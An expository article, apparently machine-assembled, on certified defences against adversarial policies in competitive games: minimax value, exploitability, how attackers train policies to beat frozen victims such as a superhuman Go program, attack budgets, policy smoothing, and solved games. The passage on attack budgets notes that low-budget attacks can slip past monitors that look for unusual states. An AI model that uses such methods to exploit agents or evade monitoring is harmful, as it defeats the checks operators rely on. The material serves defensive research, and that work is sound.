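# Provable defences against adversarial agents in two-player competitive games

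## Competitive games, adversarial opponents and worst-case value

In a two-player competitive game, each player does well only at the other's expense. Examples include chess, Go, two-player poker and simulated wrestling between robots. Programs now play several of these games better than any human. Many of the strongest learned to play through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

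Strength of this kind is an average over the opponents a program has met. But an attacker can train a second program solely to beat the first. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this against simulated robots, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) did it against the strongest public Go program of the time. A provable defence is a method of building an agent together with a mathematical proof that no opponent in a stated class can push the agent's expected result below a known level. The theory behind such proofs dates from the first half of the twentieth century, and a game with two coins illustrates most of it.

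### Games and policies

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the first player's payoff describes the outcome for both. A game that ends in a win or a loss is zero-sum if the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. *Optimal guessing in ‘Guess Who’*, a mathematical treatment of the children's board game, uses these payoffs. With them, a player who maximises expected payoff also maximises the probability of winning.

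In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then both reveal their coins. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action from what the player observes. Game theorists usually call this a strategy. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) gave each player a finite set of pure strategies and added mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the pure ones, so payoffs become expected values. In matching pennies, "always heads" is a pure strategy and "heads with probability 0.6" is a mixed one.

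Most reinforcement-learning work models games with many moves as Markov games, also known as stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In every state both players choose an action at the same time, and the state and the two actions determine the rewards and a probability distribution over the next state. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. In *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), each player tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes two special cases. In turn-based games, such as Go, only one player has a choice in each state. In a Markov decision process, the same player has the choice in every state, which makes it a single-player problem.

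An extensive-form game describes play as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance (a shuffled deck, a die), and every path ends in a payoff. The tree also records hidden information by grouping the positions that a player cannot tell apart, and a policy must use the same action probabilities at every position in a group. In matching pennies, the first player picks a side of the coin, and the second player then picks a side without knowing which of two positions they are in. Without that grouping, the second player would see the first coin and could win every round. Poker research mostly uses trees and robotics research mostly uses states, but value and best response mean the same in both.

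### The minimax theorem and the guaranteed floor

V(p, q) is the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy p and the second uses policy q. The second player's expected payoff is −V(p, q). A best response to q is a policy p that maximises V(p, q), and a best response to p is a policy q that minimises it.

If the first player must announce a policy before the second player chooses one, the second player will choose a best response. The first player should therefore pick the policy with the best worst case, which yields max_p min_q V(p, q). If the second player must announce first, the first player receives min_q max_p V(p, q). Announcing first never helps a player, so max_p min_q V(p, q) ≤ min_q max_p V(p, q). In matching pennies without randomness, the first player loses 1 when announcing first and wins 1 when the second player does, which is the largest possible gap.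 If both players can randomise, either can announce a fair coin toss without giving the opponent an advantage, and both values equal 0.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close the gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This is the minimax theorem, which MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* gives in matrix form and which in the present notation reads:

max_p min_q V(p, q) = min_q max_p V(p, q) = v

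The number v is the value of the game, the expected payoff that the first player can guarantee against every opponent. The second player can guarantee −v.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (p∗, q∗) that are best responses to each other. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium. He also observed that in two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and all equilibria give the players the same payoffs. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with the first proof that two-player zero-sum Markov games have an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the time or the history.

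The guaranteed floor follows directly from the definition. Since p∗ is a best response to q∗, no other policy does better against q∗, so V(p, q∗) ≤ V(p∗, q∗). Since q∗ is a best response to p∗, no other opponent pushes the first player lower, so V(p∗, q∗) ≤ V(p∗, q). Together, for every p and every q:

V(p, q∗) ≤ V(p∗, q∗) ≤ V(p∗, q)

The middle term is v. By the right inequality, p∗ guarantees the first player at least V(p∗, q∗), so max_p min_q V ≥ V(p∗, q∗). By the left inequality, q∗ limits the first player to at most V(p∗, q∗), so min_q max_p V ≤ V(p∗, q∗). Since max_p min_q V can never exceed min_q max_p V, all three quantities are equal.

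A defender relies on the right half. Guo and colleagues imagine a game vendor who ships p∗ as the default computer opponent. However long an attacker searches, and whatever their skill or computing power, the most damaging policy they can find is q∗, which still leaves the vendor with v. This holds even if the attacker has a full copy of p∗, as long as the random draws stay secret. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that a whole equilibrium is more than the defender needs, because it makes the attacker's side unexploitable too. Any policy that attains the outer maximum in max_p min_q V is enough.

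The floor applies to expected payoff, so individual games can still go badly. It equals v, so in a game that favours the second player, the first player is guaranteed only a limit on their expected loss. An equilibrium policy also does not necessarily profit from a weak opponent. In matching pennies, a first player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average against someone who always shows heads, but would win every round by always showing heads too.

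The derivation also assumes that the second player's payoff is −V. In a game with some common interest, an opponent can sacrifice its own payoff to do damage, and the inequality does not cover that case. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason, since even an optimal policy may be open to exploitation in a collaborative task such as driving. Liu and colleagues instead model the attacker and the agent under attack as a zero-sum pair, whatever the two agents' original relationship. Finiteness also matters, because some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value, and a robot simulator with continuous actions is not a finite game.

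### Exploitability

In matching pennies, suppose the first player shows heads with probability h and the second with probability k. The coins match with probability hk + (1 − h)(1 − k), and the first player's expected payoff per round is (2h − 1)(2k − 1).

With h = 0.5 the first factor is zero, so the payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does. This is the equilibrium policy, and the value of the game is 0. With h = 0.6 the payoff is 0.2 × (2k − 1). The second player's best response is to always play tails (k = 0), which wins the 60% of rounds in which the first player plays heads and loses the other 40%. The first player then loses an average of 0.2 a round.

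Exploitability is the size of that shortfall, measured from the value of the game:

exploitability of p = v − min_q V(p, q)

It is 0.2 for the player who shows heads 60% of the time and 0 for the fair coin. Wang and colleagues define it from the attacker's side, as the expected payoff that a best response earns above the minimax value, which gives the same number. For an attacker with full control of the opponent, Liu and colleagues use −min_q V(p, q), which omits v. Because v is a constant of the game, both versions rank policies identically, but their values differ by v, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which version each uses.

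The minimum over q is very hard to find in large games. Wang and colleagues note that exact exploitability can be computed in some small games but not in Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states. In a game without chance or draws, such as Go, a program that plays deterministically from a winning position either loses to some sequence of legal moves or cannot be beaten, so its exploitability is all or nothing. A single reachable mistake that gives away the win makes it fully exploitable.

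### How an attacker trains an adversarial policy

An attacker who cannot calculate a best response can still train towards one. Gleave and colleagues call the agent under attack the victim and hold its policy fixed, so in each state its action follows an unchanging probability distribution. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment, which reduces the two-player Markov game to a Markov decision process. The states and the attacker's actions stay the same, and the transitions and rewards follow the original game's rules with the victim's action drawn from its fixed policy.

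The attacker does not know this transition rule, but it can learn from trial games through ordinary reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates. They gave the attacker a positive reward at the end of a game it won and a negative one after a loss or a tie. The result is called an adversarial policy, which is a policy trained to beat one particular victim by ordinary play. Against the player who chooses heads 60% of the time, the attacker only has to try both moves and learn that one gains 0.2 a round on average while the other loses 0.2.

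Papers differ in how much the attacker can see. Gleave and colleagues let it observe the victim's actions but nothing inside the victim's network. Wang and colleagues also let it run the network on any input, as anyone with a copy of the program could, but not read the weights. Both assume that the victim's weights are fixed, which is realistic because developers commonly validate a model and then deploy it without changing the weights.

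In earlier work on fooling neural networks, the attacker edited the network's input directly. An adversarial example for an image classifier is typically a picture with altered pixels, often changed so slightly that a person doesn't notice. Researchers then used the same method on game-playing agents, adding similar noise to their observations. By contrast, an adversarial policy can change what the victim observes only by acting in the game. Gleave and colleagues compare it to a pedestrian, who can step into the road but cannot add noise to chosen pixels of a car's camera image or make a building disappear.

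This restriction weakens the attacker in one way, but it also removes the usual requirement that pixel attacks stay within a small distance of a genuine image. An opponent in a game may make any legal move, and over many moves it can steer play into positions that were rare or absent in the victim's training.

### Why a record against copies proves little

Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. It can reasonably be expected to produce robust agents, since the agent always trains against an opponent that is learning to win. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and that self-play tends to find and remove exploits that are easy to discover. Practical self-play with neural networks is not guaranteed to converge to one. Gleave and colleagues point out that it may never converge, or may settle in a local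 equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps either player although a very different policy would win.

The usual measure of success cannot detect the difference. Guo and colleagues describe self-play training as ending when both sides win about half their games. In a symmetric game, half is what any policy scores against itself, good or bad. Matching pennies becomes symmetric if the players take turns in the first player's role, and the average payoffs per round are then:

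| Policy | Against a fair coin | Against a copy of itself | Against its best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Heads 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Always heads | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A wider range of opponents helps only if it includes the dangerous one. This would matter less if strength were transitive, because a policy that beat the strongest opponent would also beat all the others. Strength is not transitive in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would make a superhuman program hard to exploit, but their own attackers beat such a program while losing to amateurs.

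### Certificates and empirical defences

Every trained attacker gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a best response does at least as much damage as the attacker. Suppose an attacker shows tails 70% of the time against the player who shows heads 60% of the time. The attacker wins 0.08 a round on average, so the player's exploitability is at least 0.08. The true figure is 0.2. A failed attack gives no upper bound, since a better attacker may exist.

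The upper bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that a policy does no worse than some level against every opponent in a stated class, including opponents nobody has trained yet. For the fair coin, the proof is one line of algebra. An empirical defence is supported only by test results against particular attackers.

Image classification has both provable and empirical defences, and Guo and colleagues name the most widely used of each. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It comes with a proof that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot alter the result. They rule it out for games, where the threat comes from an opponent's moves and not from perturbations. Adversarial retraining, which trains the victim further on games against a successful attacker, can be used in games, but it is an empirical defence and has no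 such proof.

In the coin game, retraining can make the player more exploitable. When the player who shows heads 60% of the time retrains against an attacker who always shows tails, it learns to always show tails too. It now wins every round against that attacker, but its exploitability has risen from 0.2 to 1 because a new attacker can win every round by showing heads. Further retraining need not converge, since the player may switch to heads and the attacker may then return to tails.

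## Deciding which opponent the guarantee must cover

Every certificate guarantees that V(p, q) ≥ c for all opponent policies q in some class Q. The highest c that any policy p can guarantee is max_p min_q V(p, q), with q restricted to Q. Enlarging Q can lower this c but never raise it, because the minimum is taken over more opponents. A developer therefore has to choose between a lower guarantee against all opponents and a higher one against a restricted class, which is useful only if real attackers can't use policies outside that class.

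### Choices to settle before the proof

The choice of Q, the set of opponent policies the guarantee covers, depends mostly on how much the attacker controls the opponent's decisions. An attacker who plays Go against an agent chooses every opposing move, so Q must contain every legal policy. In other settings, the attacker may have hijacked a machine whose original software still makes some of the decisions, so Q contains only policies that resemble the machine's ordinary behaviour.

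An opponent's access to the agent can range from watching its moves to holding a copy of its weights. An equilibrium policy guarantees the same minimum expected payoff in either case. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying reinforcement-learning agents, follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. In a game, the agent's random draws correspond to the key. A matching pennies player who chooses heads and tails with equal probability can still lose every round if the opponent can predict the random number generator.

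Limits on an attacker's computing power are harder to build into a proof. The minimum over q includes attacks that would take too much computation for anyone to find, so a single losing line voids a certificate for Go even if no feasible search would find it. A guarantee against attackers below some compute limit would be more useful in practice, but proving one means ruling out every way of finding an exploit within that limit, including search methods that nobody has invented yet. Researchers who use compute-based definitions of robustness in Go therefore rely on experiments.

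A frozen victim gives the attacker unlimited time to train against a fixed target, but a victim that keeps learning is not necessarily safer. Suppose the first player in matching pennies always shows the side that the opponent has shown more often so far, and heads when the counts are level. An opponent who knows this rule can predict every move and win every round. A certificate also covers only one policy, so each update requires a new proof. The alternative is to certify the learning rule and the current weights together as one policy in a longer game.

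The number of games matters for similar reasons. A player who uses an equilibrium policy with fresh randomness in every game can expect at least nv over n games, whatever the opponent learns. Individual results still vary. After 100 rounds of matching pennies, a player tossing a fair coin has about a 3% chance of being down 20 or more, and no opponent can change this chance. Repetition is much worse for an agent with a flaw. If a Go agent is frozen and plays deterministically, an attacker may lose a million games while searching for a winning line, but can then win every game by repeating the same moves.

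### Opponents with other motives, and more than two players

Many attacks take place in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each driver swerves left or right. Both get 1 if they choose the same side and pass safely, and 0 if they crash. "Both go left" is a Nash equilibrium, but a driver who always goes left gets 0 against someone willing to crash, so this equilibrium gives no useful guarantee.

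The maximin floor still holds because it depends only on the victim's own payoff, V. It is max_p min_q V(p, q), as before, and in this game it equals 0.5, which the victim secures by tossing a fair coin. The minimum covers every policy q the other driver might follow, whether out of malice, confusion or self-interest. This is why Liu and colleagues can treat attacker and victim as a zero-sum pair even when the two agents were originally cooperating.

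Securing the floor can, however, lower a player's payoff against an opponent who isn't adversarial. The driver who tosses a coin also gets only 0.5 against an ordinary driver who goes left, and would have got 1 by going left too. In a zero-sum game, preparing for the worst case sacrifices nothing against a rational opponent, who is already trying to produce it, but in a partly cooperative game it can sacrifice most of the benefit of cooperation.

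With three or more players, the floor also depends on whether the others act together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from both of the others pays 1 to each. If all three toss fair coins, nobody gains by changing policy and everyone's expected payoff is 0. But two players can agree to show the same side, so that the third either matches them or pays 2. If the third player tosses a fair coin, they then lose 1 a round on average, and no other policy has a better worst case. The floor is therefore −1, below the equilibrium payoff of 0, because a Nash equilibrium protects a player only against opponents who deviate one at a time.

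The minimax theorem fails in this game too. If the two opponents randomise independently and announce their policies first, the third player can always secure at least 0, so min-max is 0 while max-min is −1. Methods that rely on the two being equal therefore don't apply. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a single attacker control several agents through one joint policy, which makes the game two-player again. They leave several independent, self-interested attackers to future work.

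### Four kinds of claim

Developers can call an agent provably robust on very different grounds. The strongest ground is a certificate for the deployed policy itself, like the one for the fair coin.

A theorem may instead guarantee that a training algorithm's policies approach the most robust one after enough iterations. For example, the theorem for Liu and colleagues' two-timescale algorithm bounds the average exploitability over the whole training run, for policies stored as a table with a separate entry for every state and action. It gives no bound on the result if a developer runs the same algorithm on a neural network and stops after a week.

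Some claims hold only with a stated probability, because they rest on sampled games. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating the reliability of policies without looking inside them, was used to test a PPO-trained agent that had to reach a goal in simulation without exceeding a safety budget. The agent played 10,000 episodes under each of nine combinations of bounded disturbance to its observations and actions. It failed in about 11% of episodes under each combination, almost always by exceeding the safety budget. The upper confidence bounds on its failure rate lay between 11.3% and 11.8%, well above the permitted 5%, so it failed all nine tests. Such a bound has a small, known chance of being wrong and applies only to the conditions that produced the episodes, including the attacker.

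Finally, a bound may hold against every attacker but only for small disturbances. Its usefulness then depends on how large a disturbance a real attacker can cause compared with the largest the bound covers.

Several of these qualifications can also apply to the same guarantee. Policy smoothing, the best-known certificate for observation noise, bounds a deployed policy, but only with 95% confidence and only for small disturbances.

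### Partial control of the opponent

Liu and colleagues model a hijacked opponent with a single number, the attack budget ε. The opponent has an ordinary policy q₀. At each step the attacker's policy q₁ chooses the action with probability ε, and q₀ chooses it otherwise, so the victim faces:

q(a | s) = (1 − ε) q₀(a | s) + ε q₁(a | s)

With ε = 1 the attacker has full control, and with ε = 0 there is no attack. Suppose the other driver on the narrow road ordinarily goes left. A victim who always goes left then gets at least 1 − ε. If ε = 0.1, the victim is guaranteed at least 0.9, compared with 0.5 under full control, and can still cooperate.

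For longer games, Liu and colleagues prove a general bound on the damage. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, any victim policy p satisfies:

|V(p, q₀) − V(p, q)| ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

In the proof, the attacker shifts at most a share ε of the opponent's action probability in each state, which changes the next-state probabilities by at most 2ε in total. These changes accumulate over the game, changing the discounted shares of time spent in each state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. The average reward per step can therefore fall by up to 2ε because the opponent acts differently and by up to another 2γε/(1 − γ) because play visits different states, which together make 2ε/(1 − γ). The value of a discounted game is its average reward per step multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so the bound contains a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

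The bound requires no knowledge of the victim's network. A developer can measure the agent's score against the ordinary opponent and subtract. The trouble is that V itself can only lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if 2ε/(1 − γ)² is smaller than 1/(1 − γ). This requires:

ε < (1 − γ) / 2

At γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.005. The discounted game then effectively lasts about 100 steps, so where the bound is useful, the attacker can expect to choose fewer than 0.5 actions and hardly acts in most games.

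Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be tight when γ is close to 1, and a more direct argument does improve on it. Until the attacker's first action, the game is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Counting steps from 0, the probability that the attacker has not yet acted by step t is (1 − ε)^(t+1). After the attacker has acted, each step can cost the victim at most 1. Summing the discounted losses gives a maximum of ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)), which never exceeds the full range. For γ = 0.99, where the most a victim can have is 100, the two bounds compare as follows:

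| Attack budget ε | Expected attacker actions in 100 steps | Maximum loss, published bound | Maximum loss, direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 400 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,000 | 92 |

Even the better bound allows an attacker who controls a tenth of the moves to take almost all of the victim's payoff. Both bounds apply to every victim policy, including fragile ones that a single bad move can ruin, so a stronger guarantee requires choosing the victim's policy well. Averaging the ordinary opponent's actions into the rewards and transitions produces a new Markov game in which the attacker has full control, with exactly the same values as the partial-control game. Any method for solving two-player zero-sum Markov games can therefore produce the most robust policy for a given ε, provided the developer knows q₀.

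The budget also limits how visible an attack is. Because the distribution of visited states changes by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), a low-budget attack produces mostly familiar positions. Liu and colleagues also prove that, from the victim's view, the probabilities of the next state given the victim's own action change no more than the opponent's policy does, by any of a broad family of distance measures. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between multi-legged robots, their attacker with ε = 0.2 shifted the distribution of states much less than an attacker with full control that won equally often. A monitor that looks for strange positions could therefore miss an attack that is just as damaging.

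The floor is sound if ε is low because the original software keeps control of most moves, but an attacker who keeps ε low only to avoid being noticed can raise it at any time. In an ordinary competitive game ε is 1, and both bounds then allow the victim to lose everything.

### Policy smoothing

Instead of limiting how often the attacker acts, a certificate can limit how far the attacker distorts what the agent sees. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adapted randomised smoothing to agents that act over many steps. Their attacker adds a disturbance d_t to the agent's observation at each step t, within a total budget B for the whole game:

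√(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker can divide the budget freely and react to everything that has happened so far. In Pong, for example, it can save its budget for moments when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

The defence adds random noise of its own. Before the agent acts, it adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to every number in the observation. Suppose that with this noise, and no attack, the agent succeeds with probability at least s. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least:

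Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − B/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with noise of size σ = 1, and the adversary's budget is B = 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78. Φ(0.78) is about 0.78, so the certified success rate is 78%. It falls to 61% with B = 1 and to 24% with B = 2.

More noise reduces the effect of the attacker's budget, but it also makes the agent play worse. If doubling σ to 2 cut the ordinary success rate from 90% to 80%, the certified rate for B = 0.5 would fall from 78% to 72%.

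The proof for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly to games. Someone attacking a classifier alters a single picture and must commit to the change before the noise is drawn. In a game, the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise it has just added, and the attacker can use this in the next step. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by randomising. They then show that, for a worst-case bound, any adaptive attacker can be replaced by one who uses the entire budget on the first number in the first observation. The proof then only has to compare two normal distributions whose means are B apart, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the worst case.

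That worst case can occur, for example, in a one-step game where the agent picks the winning action only if the first number it sees is below some threshold. An attacker who shifts this number by B lowers the success rate to exactly the certified level. Improving the formula therefore requires assumptions about the game or the agent.

To certify an average score instead of a success rate, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combine the results. The certificates hold with 95% confidence because the unattacked figures are estimates from 10,000 episodes. An agent that won 9,000 of them would have a lower confidence bound of about 89.5%, and its certified success rate for B = 0.5 and σ = 1 would be 77%.

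The experiments covered four simple environments. In two of them, a one-goal version of Pong and the pole-balancing task Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified score was higher than an undefended agent's actual score under attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allowed, but the results do not establish whether the certificate was pessimistic or the attacks were weak.

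The certificate became useless in a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals. It assumes the worst case, in which one early disturbance can ruin all later play, although the game almost resets after each goal. The total budget an attacker needs to disrupt every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

### Budgets per step, and later certificates

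Wu and colleagues give the attacker a fresh budget b at every step, so the total over H steps can reach b√H. Their percentile bound guarantees that the median return under attack is at least as high as the unattacked return at percentile Φ(−b√H/σ). With b = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is the 16th percentile for a game of 100 steps and the 2nd percentile for 400 steps, and the guarantee becomes practically worthless for much longer games.

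CROP can also certify single actions. Many agents estimate the future return of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Wu and colleagues average these estimates over noisy copies of the observation and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action scores u₁ and the runner-up u₂, no disturbance smaller than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(u₂)) can change the choice. Scores of 0.7 and 0.5 with σ = 1 give a radius of about 0.26. In a deterministic environment, the same calculation shows which actions an attacker could induce at every step. A search through all the resulting games then finds the lowest possible return, which is a floor for every game and not just for the average. Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods. In Pong, the search gave a floor above zero only for small disturbances and small σ, while the certificates for Freeway were much stronger.

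Later work has mostly tightened the bounds or changed what they measure. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tighter bounds than those of Kumar and colleagues at larger budgets, most clearly in Freeway, and extends certification to other measures of disturbance and to attacks on the agent's own actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports that a smoothed agent's certified return is far below its return without noise, and proposes a training method that raises the certified return.

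An average return can also look acceptable despite rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) therefore certifies lower bounds on a risk-averse measure of the return R, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] with β below zero. If R is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its mean is 5, but this measure is about 0.7 when β = −1. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large disturbances, but too much made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds again. A year earlier, *CAMP in the Odyssey* had also aimed to improve such certificates rather than only compute them, although Li and colleagues believe their attempt is the first.

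### Why smoothing does not cover an opponent who moves freely

None of these certificates covers changes to the opponent's policy. In the model that Li and colleagues use, for instance, the attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true state. An opponent in a game changes the true state, so it can beat an agent even if the agent observes that state accurately.

The proof of policy smoothing depends on this difference. It compares the probability of each possible course of the game with and without the attack. Both probabilities contain factors for how the environment responds to what has happened so far, and these cancel because the environment follows the same rules in both cases. The opponent is part of that environment. When Kumar and colleagues certify an agent for Pong, the game program controls the other paddle with a fixed policy. If an attacker took over that paddle, the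 factors would no longer cancel and the proof would no longer establish the bound.

Treating the opponent's moves as large disturbances doesn't help. Suppose a program receives a Go board as a grid of zeros and ones for each colour. Placing one stone on a different point changes two entries. If the stone stays there for 100 observations and nothing else changes, the total disturbance is √200, or about 14. To keep B/σ at 0.5, the program would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 28 to those zeros and ones, which would make the position unreadable.

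An agent can even be immune to every disturbance of its observations and still be fully exploitable. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent in a deterministic video game could solve the observation problem by memorising a winning sequence of actions and ignoring the screen, so they made their games partly random. In matching pennies, a player who needs to match and always shows heads wins 90% of rounds against an opponent who shows heads 90% of the time. For B/σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies a win rate of at least 78%. The actual rate stays at 90% under any disturbance because the player ignores its observations, but an opponent who switches to always showing tails wins every round.

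## Solving a game, or bounding how much a fixed strategy can lose

To guard against an opponent who can make any legal move, researchers have calculated the worst case directly for several games that people play competitively. They work through the game tree, or enough of it to settle the result, because neither an attack budget nor added noise gives a useful guarantee against such an opponent. The resulting policies have the strongest certificates available, with an exploitability of zero or very nearly zero against every possible opponent.

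### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

In a finite game like chess, without chance or hidden information, the value is a win, a loss or a draw. Victor Allis defined three levels of solution for such games in 1994. An ultra-weak solution establishes the value from the starting position but gives no policy for achieving it. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of Hex, which the first player is known to win, although nobody knows how on large boards. A weak solution also gives each player a policy that secures the value from the starting position. A strong solution does the same from every legal position.

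Allis also required the policies to run on reasonable computing resources. Otherwise a short program that searches every continuation would count as a solution of chess, even though it would take impractically long to choose its first move.

A defender only needs a weak solution, because exploitability measures results from the start of the game. Like other equilibrium policies, a weak solution may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, for example by settling for a draw in a winning position.

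A proof can also skip most of the tree. To show that a player can secure a draw, a program needs only one adequate move for that player in each position, though it must consider every move by the opponent. A game of ten moves, five for each side, with ten options at every move has 10^10 possible lines of play, but only 10^5 remain once the defender's move in each position is fixed. A second proof of the same size shows that the opponent can secure a draw too. Alpha-beta search, the standard algorithm, abandons a position as soon as one reply shows that a player would never choose to enter it. It comes close to this reduction if it examines the best moves first.

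### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues began trying to solve it in 1989, stopped in 1996 because it was still too hard, and resumed in 2001 with faster computers. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The proof that solved checkers combined searches from both ends of the game. One search began with single-piece positions and added one piece at a time, computing the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. These results were compressed into 237 gigabytes. The other search worked forward from the opening to find lines that reached this database. Checkers suits the method because captures are compulsory, so pieces leave the board quickly. Tournament games begin with one of roughly 300 three-move openings, and the proof needed only 19 of them.

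The forward search examined around 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game. Schaeffer and colleagues stored only the top of the proof, about 10^7 positions. If a game goes beyond the stored part, the program repeats the search for the missing part, which takes about two minutes.

Othello has an estimated 10^28 positions, about 20 million times as many as checkers. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), a single-author preprint, reports that Othello is also a draw. Takizawa listed nearly three million positions that can arise after ten moves, estimated their values with an existing program, Edax, and selected 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove the draw. Confirming these estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions, for which Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Takizawa gives no total computing time, but at the reported search speed, a single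 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years.

Much of this work went into positions that Edax had rated as clearly won or lost. Takizawa concludes that a solver can't simply trust such ratings. Some of these positions took unusually long to solve, and he suspects that Edax makes large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. An adversarial policy tends to search for such positions.

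Takizawa describes his result as only just meeting the definition of a weak solution, since Edax still needs a lot of computation to choose a move in some borderline positions. The proof also depends on correct software and hardware. Takizawa argues that a stray error is very unlikely to change the value of the game, as do Schaeffer and colleagues. This argument supports the value more strongly than the policy. If the program has wrongly recorded a lost position as a draw and the agent's policy relies on it, an opponent can steer play there and win, even though the game itself is still a draw.

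### Exploitability in Kuhn poker

Working backwards from the end of the game fails when players have hidden information. In poker, whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which depends on how the opponent plays other hands. A position therefore has no fixed value that a program could store in a table.

Kuhn poker is a standard small example. Each player puts 1 into the pot and receives one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 passes or bets 1 more. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a pass, player 2 can also pass, which ends the betting, or bet 1. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 after a called bet and 1 otherwise. Each player has six information sets, which are groups of positions that the player cannot tell apart.

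Suppose player 1 ignores the card and picks each option with probability 0.5. Player 2 knows this and works out a best response. With a queen, the opposing card is equally likely to be the jack or the king. If player 1 bets, calling wins 2 or loses 2, for an average of 0, which is better than losing 1 by folding. If player 1 passes, betting wins 1 in the half of games where player 1 folds and averages 0 in the rest, so it is worth 0.5. The same reasoning for the other cards gives:

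| Player 2's card | Best response to a pass | Best response to a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet: −0.5 | Fold: −1 |
| Queen | Bet: 0.5 | Call: 0 |
| King | Bet: 1.5 | Call: 2 |

All six situations are equally likely, so player 2 wins an average of 2.5/6, or about 0.417, per game. The value of Kuhn poker to player 1 is −1/18, or about −0.056. Player 1's random policy therefore has an exploitability of about 0.417 − 0.056 = 0.361.

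### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Linear programming can find an equilibrium of a small poker game exactly, but efficient versions need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), whose memory use grows only linearly with that number. In CFR, two simulated players play each other repeatedly and adjust their policies after each iteration.

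Regret measures how much better a player could have done with the benefit of hindsight. If the players used policies p_t and q_t in iteration t, then player 1's average regret after T iterations is:

(1/T) max_p Σ_t [V(p, q_t) − V(p_t, q_t)]

Calculating this by comparing all policies is infeasible even in small games. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 deterministic policies. CFR instead keeps one running total for each action at each information set.

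To update the total for an action, CFR takes the value of always choosing that action at the information set and subtracts the value of the player's current policy there. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it. "Counterfactual" refers to the assumption that the player tries to reach it.

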